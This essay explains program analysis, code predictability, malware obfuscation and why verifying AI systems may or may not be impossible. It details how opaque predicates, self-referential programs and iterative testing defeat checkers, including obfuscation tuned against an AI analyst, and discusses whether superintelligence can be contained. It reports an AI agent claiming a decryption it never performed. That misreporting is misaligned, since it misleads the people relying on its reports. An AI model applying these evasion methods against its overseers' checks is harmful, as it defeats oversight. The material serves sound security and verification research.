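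Infer relies on stored summaries to give warnings during code review. *Moving Fast with Software Verification*, by Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, describes a nightly run that took more than four hours and stored a summary of each procedure. During the day, Infer reused these summaries to analyze changes, with a target of commenting on a change within ten minutes on average.

More recent tools use the same design on even larger programs. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of Infer that looks for code that can run forever. It analysed the Linux kernel, by then 26 million lines, in 10 minutes and 35 seconds on a 32-core machine. It found more than 30 previously unknown bugs in about 50 million lines of open-source code, along with 203 false alarms. Meta also ran the part of the tool that detects endless recursion on changes to its website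 code, which had grown to hundreds of millions of lines. Within a few weeks, this check had stopped tens of faulty procedures from entering the code, with almost no false alarms.

A tool can process a huge program and still miss most of its bugs. Infer missed most of the vulnerabilities in the tests by Tang and colleagues. Infer also has to build a program before analysing it. The 2021 release failed to do so in 232 cases and the 2026 release in 108, mostly because external components that the projects use were missing.

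### Why ordinary code has short summaries

The Linux result depended on the fact that few of the kernel's procedures walk through a whole data structure, so most received simple summaries that mention no lists. In a mail server that Calcagno and colleagues examined more closely, only 18 of about 1,650 procedures had preconditions with complex data structures. They write that "there is no deep reason for our scalability", except perhaps that they look for small summaries.

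Such summaries exist because of how people divide up programs. A programmer who calls a procedure usually knows its name, its parameters and roughly what it does, but hasn't read its code. This works only if the procedure's effects are limited and mostly pass through its parameters and result. Procedures with unexpected effects elsewhere cause trouble for other programmers even before anyone runs an analyser. The boundaries that let people work without reading each other's code are also convenient places for the analyser to put summaries. Gradient descent doesn't have to divide a network into parts that people can work on separately, so whether trained networks still contain such boundaries is an empirical question.

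RacerD, a part of Infer that looks for data races in Java programs, relies on programmers' habits even more directly. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them changes it. There are too many possible orders of events to check them all. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD* that for two threads with 40 instructions each, a computer that examined a billion orders per second would need 3.4 million years.

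Programmers can't consider all those orders either. They follow simple rules instead, such as holding a lock while using shared data or keeping some data to a single thread. RacerD therefore summarises each procedure by listing the memory it reads or writes, with a note of whether it holds a lock and which threads may run it. It then compares the entries in pairs. Suppose these two methods belong to a class that several threads use:

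```
synchronized void set() { count = 2; }
int get() { return count; }
```

The word `synchronized` means that `set` holds a lock while it runs. RacerD records a write to `count` with a lock and a read of `count` without one. Since the read doesn't wait for the lock, the read and the write can happen at once, and RacerD reports a race.

Many of RacerD's other decisions are guesses about what programmers mean. If code uses a lock, RacerD assumes that several threads will run it. If a programmer has marked a variable `volatile`, a Java keyword for certain shared variables, RacerD assumes that the programmer knows what they are doing and reports no races on it. These guesses worked well at Facebook. Engineers fixed more than 2,500 of the reported issues while converting part of the Android app to use several threads. They learned of only three races that RacerD had missed in the converted code,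 all because of errors in the tool. There may have been others, because races are hard to notice.

### Where summaries fail

RacerD usually treats two accesses as touching the same memory only if both use the same expression, such as `this.count`. It can therefore miss a race when different expressions refer to the same memory. It can also miss one when a procedure creates an object, passes it to another thread and then changes it, because RacerD still treats the object as belonging to the first thread. Blackshear and colleagues tried to track aliases and escaping objects more accurately, but this produced so many false alarms that they never deployed it.

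RacerD can also miss errors when the variable names match, because it counts locks without checking which ones they are. If one thread holds lock A while writing a variable and another holds lock B while reading it, neither waits for the other, but RacerD reports nothing because both threads hold a lock. Naming the locks in the summary would let the tool catch this error, but it would then have to work out when two names refer to the same lock.

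With a callback, the analyser may be unable to determine which summary to use. A callback is a procedure that one part of a program hands to another to call later. Linux device drivers, for example, give the kernel procedures to run when something happens to a device, and the kernel calls them through pointers. Calcagno and colleagues treated such calls as calls to unknown procedures and assumed that these used separate memory. If the callback changes the caller's data, the resulting summary is wrong.

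Object-oriented programs pose a similar difficulty. The line `shape.draw()` may run different code for a circle and a square, and the analyser often can't determine which shape it is. To avoid missing an attack, Zoncolan considers every procedure the call could reach, even though some may never run there. Reflection, a language feature that lets a program look up a procedure by a name it builds as text while running, adds to the procedures a call could reach. The name may not appear anywhere in the code.

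Finally, analysing a procedure without its callers can lose information that the callers would supply. Calcagno and colleagues ran their tool on a Windows driver of about 10,000 lines. SpaceInvader had earlier proved the driver free of pointer errors, using hand-written code that imitated the driver's surroundings. Their tool found summaries for all 121 procedures without such code. But for the procedure that handles device removal, it inferred a precondition so narrow that it excluded many paths through the code, and the tool could not match the earlier proof.

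## Does it matter that people write repetitive code?

RacerD works partly because programmers have habits, such as holding a lock while they use shared data. Perhaps program analysis succeeds in general because people write the same kinds of code again and again. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) made a version of this idea measurable in *On the Naturalness of Software*. They argued that programming languages allow an enormous variety of programs, but the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive, so a statistical model can predict them. They called such code "natural", by analogy with natural languages like English. Naturalness now means the statistical regularity of human-written code, measured by how well a language model predicts it.

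### Measuring predictability

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token in a text. In code, a token is a unit such as a name, number, keyword or bracket. Hindle and colleagues used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of a token from the n − 1 tokens before it by counting. If `i < 10` occurs 200 times in a collection of code and a semicolon follows it 180 times, a 4-gram model gives the semicolon a probability of about 180/200 = 0.9. In practice, the model also reserves a little probability for sequences that never occurred in the collection, which would otherwise have a probability of zero.

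The surprise of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over a text of N tokens, a₁ to a_N:

H = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

If a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the cross-entropy is their average, 1.75 bits.

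Each bit is a factor of two, so a difference of a few bits is large. Predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 256 equally likely options at 8 bits, but only four at 2 bits.

Hindle and colleagues measured ten Java projects of about 60,000 to 1.5 million lines, C programs from ten categories of Ubuntu applications, and two collections of English texts. They trained each model on nine tenths of a collection, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. For English, the cross-entropy was about 10 bits when the model used only the overall frequency of each word, and just under 8 bits when it used longer contexts. Java was much more predictable, with some results below 2 bits. Almost all the benefit of context came from the previous two or three tokens.

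Java's grammar is much stricter than English grammar, and often allows only one next token. To find out whether this explained the result, Hindle and colleagues trained a 3-gram model on each project and tested it on the other nine. Every model predicted unseen lines from its own project better than it predicted the other projects. All ten projects follow the same grammar, so grammar alone should not produce this difference. Models trained on the Ubuntu categories also did better within their own category. The version of *On the Naturalness of Software* in *Communications of the ACM* gives a cross-entropy of 3 to 4.5 bits within a category, and typically 5 to 5.5 bits between categories.

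Java's grammar therefore can't be the only source of regularity, but the test doesn't show how much of the gap between Java and English the grammar explains. The test also favoured a project's own model, because the unseen lines often came from the same files as the training lines and used the same names.

### Are surprising lines wrong?

If correct code is repetitive, an unusual line may be a mistake. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015), in *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, tested this on the histories of ten Java projects. They found 8,296 changes whose descriptions contained words such as "bug" or "fix". They treated the lines deleted in these changes as buggy and the lines added as the repair. Their model combined n-grams from the rest of the project with recent patterns from the file being checked.

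In repairs that deleted at most two lines, the buggy lines averaged about 1.7 bits more surprise than other lines, and the new lines averaged about 1.6 bits less than the buggy ones. Across all repairs that deleted up to 30 lines, these differences were only about 0.8 and 0.55 bits, perhaps because a large repair also replaces lines that weren't wrong. In one small repair, a programmer working on the networking library Netty had called `setSuccess` instead of `trySuccess`, which the same file used three times. Correcting the call reduced the line's surprise from 5.96 bits to 1.34.

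Buggy lines and other lines overlap a lot in how surprising they are. Even for the smallest repairs, their average surprise differs by only 0.56 standard deviations. If surprise followed a bell curve in both groups, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random other line only about 65% of the time. Buggy lines are also rare, with about 660 unchanged lines in the data for each one, so most surprising lines are not buggy.

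Some bugs look ordinary. One programmer copied a line containing the variable `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. Because the line already occurred elsewhere, its surprise was low, and fixing the name raised it by 5.75 bits. But a correct line that wrote to a log looked suspicious only because the project had contained nothing like it before.

Surprise can still help people decide where to look for bugs. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by surprise alone and inspected the top 5%, they did only 17% better than choosing lines at random. Some types of line, such as package declarations, have high surprise but are rarely wrong. When the ranking also accounted for each line's type and how often that type had been buggy in the past, it did more than twice as well as random choice. It was then about as effective, for the same inspection effort, as PMD and FindBugs,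 two widely used static bug finders for Java. Ranking these tools' warnings by surprise also made the tools more effective for the same effort.

Although matching two bug finders isn't a high standard, given how much such tools miss, the ranking did it with little more than token counts and a record of past bugs. It contains no rules about locks or null pointers.

### How much of the repetition is punctuation?

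In Java, an opening bracket always follows `while`, so predicting it is easy. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019) argued in *Natural Software Revisited* that such tokens had made code look more repetitive than it is. When they removed separators, operators and keywords, the remaining code was only slightly more predictable than English. Rahman's thesis behind the paper, *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (2018), reports that these three kinds of token make up 59% of Java code, and that 40% of pairs of neighbouring tokens end in a separator.

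Rahman and colleagues also objected to the 2012 study's choice of English texts. One collection came from Project Gutenberg, whose books range from Saint Augustine to Oscar Wilde, while each Java project has a single subject. For a fairer comparison, they used discussions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. This technical English was about as repetitive as code. *Is Code Really More 'Natural' Than English?*, an online summary of the study by Rahman and colleagues, puts the remaining difference for Java at roughly 10% to 20%.

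Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They removed keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" from the English. With a 3-gram model, the gap between Java and English then grew from about 3 bits to about 5.5. In a later paper, the same group attributes the disagreement to how each team removed the syntax. Rahman's thesis also describes reducing the Stack Overflow text to word stems, so that "open" and "opened" count as the same word. Stemming makes English easier to predict, which may explain part of the difference.

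How much more repetitive code is than English depends heavily on the method and on the kind of English. Casalnuovo and colleagues found that the gap in predictability between Java and English shrank from 3.4–4 bits to just under 1 bit when they gave neural language models the grammatical structure of the text along with the words. United States federal law and cooking recipes were only slightly more than 1 bit harder to predict than Java.

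Resemblance between programs matters more for program analysis, and Rahman and colleagues found a good deal of it even after removing the syntax. Programs tend to use the standard Java libraries in similar ways. A banking program and a hospital program, for instance, open and close a file with the same sequence of calls.

Programmers also choose familiar forms when the language allows others. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, rewrote code without changing what it does, for example by replacing `i = i + 1` with `i = 1 + i`. The rewritten versions were generally less predictable than the originals. In a separate experiment, people tended to prefer the version that a language model rated as more probable. The computer runs both versions equally well, so Casalnuovo and colleagues attribute the preference to the needs of the people who write and read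 the code.

### From predictable text to predictable behaviour

Predictable code is not necessarily easy to analyse. `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` behave identically, but one can be more predictable than the other, so cross-entropy is not a semantic property and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. A computer can calculate cross-entropy for any program, but the result doesn't settle any question about what the program does.

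Surprising text can be easy to analyse. If we rename `x` to `qz7_kk` in the loop that counts to ten, a language model gives the text a lower probability, but the range analysis takes the same steps and reaches the same result.

Predictable text can also be very hard to analyse. The Goldbach program consists of a starting value, a `while` loop and an addition, like countless harmless programs. Here is a version with a different test:

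```
n = 4
while is_even(n):
    n = n + 2
forbidden_action()
```

Since `n` starts at 4 and grows by 2, it is always even, so the program never reaches the forbidden action. An analyser that tracks whether numbers are odd or even can prove this at once. If we replace `is_even` with `is_sum_of_two_primes`, proving that the program never reaches the forbidden action means proving Goldbach's conjecture. The two programs differ in only one name, and we can learn almost nothing from that name about how hard each program is to check.

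Repetition can still help analysers like Astrée, though less directly. Its makers worked out a special description for digital filters, and they could reuse it many times because filters of the same form occur throughout flight control software. The first filter was no easier to handle, but if every engineer had designed filters differently, the team might have needed new mathematics for each one. Coverity's rule about locks similarly depends on many programs using locks in the same way.

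The repetition that helps here is in a program's operations and the dependencies between them, rather than in its sequence of tokens. Rahman's thesis comes closer to measuring this by representing Java programs as graphs of method calls and control structures. The most common 20% of small graphs accounted for about 81% of all occurrences, and these graphs were more repetitive than token sequences from the same programs.

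Predictable text and analysable behaviour may also have a common cause. A programmer who wants colleagues to understand the code has reason to use familiar expressions and to limit the effects of each procedure. The familiar expressions lower the cross-entropy, and the limited effects allow short summaries. Randomly generated programs need not have either feature.

This explanation is plausible, but the studies of naturalness don't test it. Ray and colleagues showed that surprise helps to rank an analyser's warnings, not that the analyser makes fewer errors on predictable code. A direct test would compare false alarms and missed bugs in programs of similar size and purpose but different cross-entropy.

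### Language models as bug finders

Today's large language models learn from the regularity of code on a much larger scale. In the first stage of training, the loss L is the cross-entropy on vast amounts of text, including code. But these models use far more context than the three tokens of a 4-gram model, and developers train them further to do tasks. A model working as an agent can follow a value through several files, run the program and try out an attack, so its success doesn't come only from noticing odd lines.

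On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI said that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of them. Another article titled *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws had survived for years and that website operators around the world took services offline as a precaution.

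Experts had already examined the PHP interpreter, the program that runs PHP code. In 2024 the security company Quarkslab spent almost two months on it and found 27 vulnerabilities, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. The auditors may not have examined the code that needed fixing in 2026.

Even important, widely used code can therefore contain serious errors that people and their tools miss for years. Consistent with this, CodeQL gave no relevant warnings about most of the vulnerable versions in the test by Tang and colleagues. Analysis works on ordinary code in the sense that it can prove some properties of some programs and find many bugs with little effort, but serious bugs may still remain.

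The PHP case is impressive, but it is a single success, and we can't tell from it how many flaws the models missed or how many false reports they produced. The models also may not have worked alone. Experts cited by EconoTimes stress the role of human judgement and guidance.

False reports matter less when someone can test them. Popular AI reports that AI helped researchers turn the PHP flaws into working attacks. A working attack proves the flaw exists, even if the method that suggested it is unreliable. Even a model that is wrong nine times out of ten can be very useful if its suggestions are easy to test.

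There is no comparable test for the absence of flaws. If a language model searches a program and finds nothing, the program may be safe or the model may have missed something. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the model finds such flaws when they are present. A proof by a sound analyser such as Astrée doesn't depend on such a rate.

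## What happens when the author is trying to defeat the analyser?

The earlier studies examined code by programmers who had no reason to hide anything from an analyser. An adversarial author is a person or automatic process that shapes a program so that a checker gets it wrong. Pérez-Acle ran simulations with random programs, which nobody had designed to be easy or hard to check, and with programs he built from a checker's own code to defeat that checker.

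### Random programs and hostile ones

The random programs ran on a simple simulated machine that stores a few numbers. An instruction might add one to a number, jump to another instruction or perform a forbidden action. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they eventually performed the forbidden action. The checker ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the action had not occurred by then.

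With a limit of 8 steps, the checker caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs of 24 instructions. That share fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 128 steps, the checker caught every unsafe program at every length. These figures exclude programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify as safe or unsafe, which may include some of the hardest.

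Most of the random programs were easy to check, probably because a short random program usually does whatever it is going to do almost at once. At every length, half of the unsafe programs performed the forbidden action within their first 6 steps. To delay it much longer, a program needs something like a loop that ends at the right moment, and random instructions rarely produce one. The habits of human programmers can't explain the result, because random programs have no meaningful names, procedures or familiar idioms. However, longer programs needed longer test runs, and Pérez-Acle proves that no fixed number of steps is enough for all programs.

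The hostile programs work like this:

```
def d():
    if checker(source_of_d, T) == "safe":
        forbidden_action()
```

The checker has to determine whether `d` performs the forbidden action within its first T steps. `source_of_d` stands for the program's own text. A program can produce its own text without being infinitely long, because it can store a template of itself with a gap and fill the gap with a copy of the template. If the checker quickly returns "safe", `d` performs the forbidden action. If it returns "unsafe", `d` does nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases, just as the procedure D was wrong about G in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable.

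Pérez-Acle built such programs for eight checkers, with eight values of T from 8 to 1,024. One checker simulated the program for all T steps. Of the seven that needed less computation, one simulated it for T/2 steps, one simulated it for √T steps, one searched its text for the forbidden action, one judged it by its length, one always said "safe", one always said "unsafe", and one flipped a coin. The simulations used fixed random seeds, so a program could presumably reproduce the coin flip. Each of these seven checkers was wrong every time about the programs built from its own code.

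The full simulation was right every time. After T steps, the simulated `d` is still running the checker and has not acted, so "safe" is correct for the first T steps. The real `d` can perform the forbidden action soon afterwards.

Pérez-Acle cautions that other ways of generating random programs would give different error rates, and that the simulations don't show how common hostile programs are in practice. The result also applies only to checkers that must always answer "safe" or "unsafe". He also simulated four sound checkers that could withhold approval. The hostile program now searched for an approval of itself and would perform the forbidden action if it found one. None of the checkers approved the program built against it, and none of these programs performed the action in 100,000 steps.

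These programs are safe because the approval they search for doesn't exist. The checkers' only failure was not approving them. An adversary can make a sound checker reject harmless programs, but can't make it approve a harmful one unless the checker has a bug.

### Conditions that are hard to resolve

An antivirus scanner needs evidence that a program is harmful, because if it rejected every program it couldn't prove safe, it would reject most ordinary software. Malware authors hide that evidence through obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to analyse.

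Obfuscators often use opaque predicates. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, describe these as conditions whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance but an analyser has difficulty determining. Here is a harmless example with a whole number `x`:

```
if x * (x + 1) % 2 == 0:
    print("Hello")
else:
    print("Goodbye")
```

The expression `% 2` gives the remainder after division by 2. Either `x` or `x + 1` is even, so their product is even and the program always prints "Hello". But an analyser that tracks only ranges concludes that the remainder is 0 or 1, and that the program might print either word. An analyser that tracks whether numbers are odd or even has the same problem if it records only that `x` could be either. It has to consider even and odd values of `x` separately to find that the product is always even.

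The analyser's makers could add this step, much as the Astrée team added a description for digital filters. But Airbus engineers had no reason to respond by designing filters that Astrée couldn't handle, whereas a malware author can replace a condition as soon as analysers can resolve it.

Some conditions are hard for an analyser to resolve even when its makers know exactly how the conditions work. The logic problem 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies all of its clauses. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. No known method is fast on every formula, although the best methods improved a great deal in October 2026.

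Suppose an obfuscator picks a formula that no choice of values satisfies. The program picks values at random and takes a certain branch only if they satisfy the formula, so it never takes that branch. Each run tests only one choice of values, but to prove that the branch is never taken, an analyser has to show that every choice fails, which means solving the 3-SAT problem.

### Three worms and a detector

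Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested these ideas on three worms (programs that spread from computer to computer) in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They built a tool that replaces fixed numbers in a program, such as memory addresses, with calculations that always give the same numbers but are hard to work out without running them. An analyser then has trouble telling which procedure the program calls, or whether two instructions use the same memory.

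Four commercial virus scanners recognised all three original worms. After the tool rewrote the worms, Kaspersky and Ikarus recognised none of them. McAfee and AntiVir each still recognised two, because they also looked for certain bytes in the worms' data, which the tool had not changed. These scanners mostly compared a program's text with known patterns, so their failures after the text changed are unsurprising.

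Moser and colleagues also tested a research detector that looked for behaviour. It searched for code that finds the name of its own file and then copies that file, as a worm does to spread. Renaming variables or inserting useless instructions would not have fooled it, but it missed all three rewritten worms. The detector relied on another program to translate machine code into readable instructions, and that program could no longer follow the order in which the instructions run. Hidden calculations simpler than hard logic problems were enough to cause this.

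Obfuscation made programs larger and slower. The code of ordinary Linux programs grew by 237% on average with the simpler calculations, and sometimes to 30 times its original size with large logic formulas. Processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer on average. Moser and colleagues point out that this matters little to a malware author, whose program runs on somebody else's computer. Obfuscation also caused 11 of 774 Linux programs to crash.

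The experiment used only three worms and one research detector, and the researchers had not yet seen the technique in real malware. But it shows that a detector can perform well on existing malware and fail completely against programs designed to evade it.

### The same method on friendly and hostile code

A year later, Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, examined taint tracking, which defenders used on both benign and malicious software. Taint tracking marks data from a chosen source, such as the network, and follows the marks as the program copies the data. If marked data reaches a dangerous place, such as a database command, an attacker may be controlling the program. Zoncolan follows attackers' text similarly, but without running the program.

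According to Cavallaro and colleagues, taint tracking is quite robust at detecting attacks on benign software. It usually ignores information that moves without being copied. For instance, if one variable is either 0 or 1, a program can give a second variable the same value without copying it, by setting the second to 1 if the first is 1 and to 0 otherwise. Benign programs leak little information this way, and an outside attacker can't change their code to leak more. But malware authors can add as many of these indirect routes as they like, because they have "complete control over malware code".

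The tracker could also mark indirectly transferred information, but then it would raise many more false alarms. Cavallaro and colleagues give the example of a program that downloads data and chooses a file name based on the data's format. Information from the network affects which file the program opens, so a tracker that looks for remotely controlled malware would flag this harmless program. The makers of benign software can resolve such alarms by adding annotations to their code, but defenders can't trust a malware author's annotations.

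The tracker could be certain of missing nothing only if it marked everything a suspicious program writes after reading any marked data. It would then provide no more information than a record of what the program read and wrote.

### Running the code and refusing it

Moser and colleagues recommend running suspicious programs, because most obfuscation has no effect on what a program does. An analyst can put the program in a sealed environment and watch whether it copies itself, whatever its code looks like. But the analyst sees only what the program does in those runs. Some malware waits for a command from its author before doing any harm. Other malware checks whether someone is analysing it. Cavallaro and colleagues mention that the worm MyDoom did this by timing its own execution.

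Defenders can also treat obfuscation as evidence that a program is malicious. Moser's rewritten programs looked unusual, and Sheridan and Sherr doubt that an obfuscator can hide the fact that it changed a program. But honest companies obfuscate software too, so a scanner that blocked every obfuscated program would also block legitimate ones. Schrittwieser, Katzenbeisser and colleagues (2016) report in *Protecting Software through Obfuscation* that almost all new malware uses some obfuscation, but so do Skype and systems that prevent the copying of films and music.

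A checker that doesn't have to accept all honest software can be stricter. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a format for small programs that extend the Linux kernel, as an example that admits only programs it can prove safe. It rejects any extension too obscure to analyse, and the author has to write a clearer one. Obfuscation then gives an attacker no advantage unless the verifier has a bug.

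### Hard problems with recognisable answers

An analyser doesn't always need to solve the logic problem in an opaque predicate. 3-SAT is hard in the worst case, but the formulas an obfuscator generates may be easier. To generate reliably hard formulas, Sheridan and Sherr chose random ones with six clauses per variable. They used an earlier theorem to show that any proof that these formulas are unsatisfiable is exponentially long if it uses resolution, a standard proof method.

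They then defeated their own construction with simple counting. A random clause with three alternatives fails for one in eight combinations of its variables' values. A given choice of values therefore satisfies all 6n clauses with probability (7/8)⁶ⁿ. Since there are 2ⁿ choices, the expected number of satisfying choices is

2ⁿ · (7/8)⁶ⁿ ≈ 0.9ⁿ

For 100 variables this is about 0.00002, so at most one formula in 50,000 has any solution. An analyser can check that a formula looks random, count its clauses and variables, and delete the branch without proving that the formula has no solution. According to Sheridan and Sherr's analysis, this test recognises every predicate their method generates, as long as the formula passes the randomness check.

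The obfuscator could try to mix in similar formulas that do have solutions, so that deleting branches would sometimes break the program. Sheridan and Sherr argue that nobody knows how to make these without leaving other recognisable traces. They conjecture that all opaque predicates have a similar weakness, because an obfuscator has to generate hard problems whose answers it already knows. Their attack shows that a guarantee against analysers that demand proof may offer little protection against one that accepts a tiny risk of error.

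### AI as the analyst

Schrittwieser and colleagues concluded that even basic obfuscation hinders fast, automatic analysis, but that a skilled person with good tools can often defeat the obfuscation. Antivirus companies receive far too many files for people to examine each one. AI systems can now do part of this work.

In August 2025, Microsoft presented a system that uses language models and analysis tools to examine suspicious files. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, 98% of the Windows drivers the system flagged in public datasets were malicious, and it found 83% of the malicious ones. It did worse on files that Microsoft's other automatic tools couldn't classify. ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent* reports that about 90% of the files it flagged in that group were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware.

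*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) compared the same programs with and without protection. Experts wrote 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. The AI agents received each program's machine code but not its source code. For most programs they also received supporting material, such as a game's manual or samples of network traffic. Each program had six tasks, such as undoing the effects of a mock virus without damaging the user's data. Protection reduced the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and the scores of weaker models to almost zero. The newer GPT-6 Astra mostly kept its score, but each point cost 1.5 times as much.

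In April 2026, researchers at Elastic Security Labs also tested an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on versions of a small password-checking program with different amounts of obfuscation. According to their report, *The Cost of Understanding*, the model solved 8 of the 20 versions that the researchers could evaluate, but none of the seven with several layers of obfuscation. It solved the unprotected version for $0.43, while failed attempts cost $4.83 on average. The researchers stopped attempts that made no progress, and they think the model might have solved more with a larger budget and some guidance.

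These costs matter because there is so much malware. Spence and colleagues cite an estimate of 732,000 new malicious samples a day. At $4.83 each, examining them all would cost about $3.5 million a day, although many are probably near-copies of one another.

Quarkslab's *Defeating AI assisted reverse engineering or at least trying to* describes AI agents that had to recover hidden text from protected programs. The agents often succeeded without removing the obfuscation, typically by finding the code that decodes the text and running that code or a translation of it. However, their reports were unreliable, and Quarkslab found that they sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. One agent found a file containing the answers and then described in detail a decryption that it had never performed.

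Simplifying the code can also change its meaning. In *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 reduced a standard measure of the complexity of real malware by about 60%, but it had trouble preserving what the code computes when the obfuscation used complicated arithmetic. A model trained specifically for this task preserved the meaning better. Virtualisation obfuscates a program by translating it into an invented instruction set and adding an interpreter to run it. *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026) reports that a model identified the main parts of that interpreter with 99.8% accuracy without running the program, but an analyst still has to work out what the translated program does.

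*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the security company Intezer had used AI to turn the machine code of a backdoor from the hacking group Turla back into source code.

Obfuscators have begun to target AI analysts. In late October 2026 a developer released Blind LLM Agents, a tool intended to protect commercial software. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) reports that SentinelLABS researchers soon found 210 files with signs of the tool on VirusTotal, which runs many virus scanners on uploaded files. Two appeared to be test versions of a program for stealing from bank customers.

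When the researchers gave one of these two files to an AI agent and told it about the tool's tricks, the agent worked out the program's main behaviour without running it. In a separate test on two of the tool's published examples, an agent that wasn't told about the tricks hit its budget limit before finishing its report, but had already reached the same main conclusions. SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* adds that defenders can use the tool's traps as signatures for detecting it.

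Obfuscation now delays the strongest AI analysts more often than it stops them, though in many of these tests the model had to recover something the researchers knew was there.

### Three advantages of an adversarial author

Malware authors know a lot about the checkers they face, because they can buy the scanners and read the research. Pérez-Acle's hostile programs depend completely on this knowledge. The one built to defeat the checker that always outputs "safe" performs the forbidden action almost at once, so a short test run would catch it. Defenders can therefore benefit from using several different checkers and keeping some secret, at least until a malware author obtains a copy.

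An adversarial author can also choose almost any code that has the intended effect. Ordinary programmers could do the same, but they choose code that their colleagues can maintain. A malware author can accept code that is several times larger and that nobody else could understand.

The third advantage is that the author can test against the analyser repeatedly. Elastic's researchers developed obfuscation against Opus 4.6 this way. They gave each version to a fresh copy of the model and read its reasoning to find out what had helped it. They had AI write an improved version, and repeated this until the model failed. AI did much of the work here, so an adversarial author doesn't have to be a person. Malware authors may run similar tests on VirusTotal. The same uploader submitted both suspected bank-theft programs, and the service showed no sign that anyone had distributed them.

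Honest programmers also run checkers repeatedly. A Kotlin programmer may change a function several times before the type checker accepts it, which is harmless because the checker is sound. With a tool like Coverity's, which ignores code it can't handle, repeated changes can also remove the warning without fixing the error. An adversarial author is looking for that result, which an honest programmer has reason to avoid.

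## Which impossibility results apply to a neural network?

Gradient descent only lowers a loss, unlike malware authors, who shape their code to defeat scanners. Even so, several authors have used Rice's theorem and related results to argue that nobody can verify an advanced AI system. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument of this kind, about machines far more intelligent than any person.

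They imagine that people keep such a machine isolated and want to know whether it is safe to run. A control procedure has to block program R on input D if running it would harm people, and allow it otherwise. It therefore needs a function Harm(R, D) that is always right. To prove that no such function exists, they use a program much like `t` in the proof of Rice's theorem. This program runs an arbitrary computation and then does harm.

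To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and perform at least one harmful operation. They doubt that restricting the machine would help, because they expect people to want to use it against epidemics, poverty and climate change. They think such work requires a general programming language and the state of the world as input.

CSER replied that the theorem only covers arbitrary programs, and that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the ones they carry out. CSER still does not expect AI systems to be easy to predict, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

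The ability to run any program also isn't enough to make safety undecidable. A Python interpreter can run any program, and no algorithm can determine which programs will make it delete a file. But if we remove every operation that changes the disk, the interpreter will never delete a file, and we can prove this without predicting what any program does. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is about predicting a whole run, although Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, describes their result as being about whether an action will cause harm. A guard that inspects each action just before it happens doesn't have to predict whether the program will reach that action, but it does need a way to identify harmful actions.

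A better objection to CSER's reply is that its examples are programs written by engineers who understood why they work, and a proof can often follow the engineer's reasoning. Nobody has such reasoning for a trained network. CSER is right that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, but programmers also work to keep their code understandable, and gradient descent involves neither kind of effort.

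This objection means that the successes of software verification are weaker evidence about networks than CSER suggests. It doesn't restore the impossibility, because a network that nobody understands is still one particular program. It also doesn't show that the network is hard to check. Nobody designed Pérez-Acle's random programs either, and most of them were easy to check.

### Networks that always stop

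A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. One pass through the network performs a fixed sequence of calculations and stops. If the input length is limited, there are finitely many inputs, so a procedure could try them all. Any precise question about the outputs is therefore decidable.

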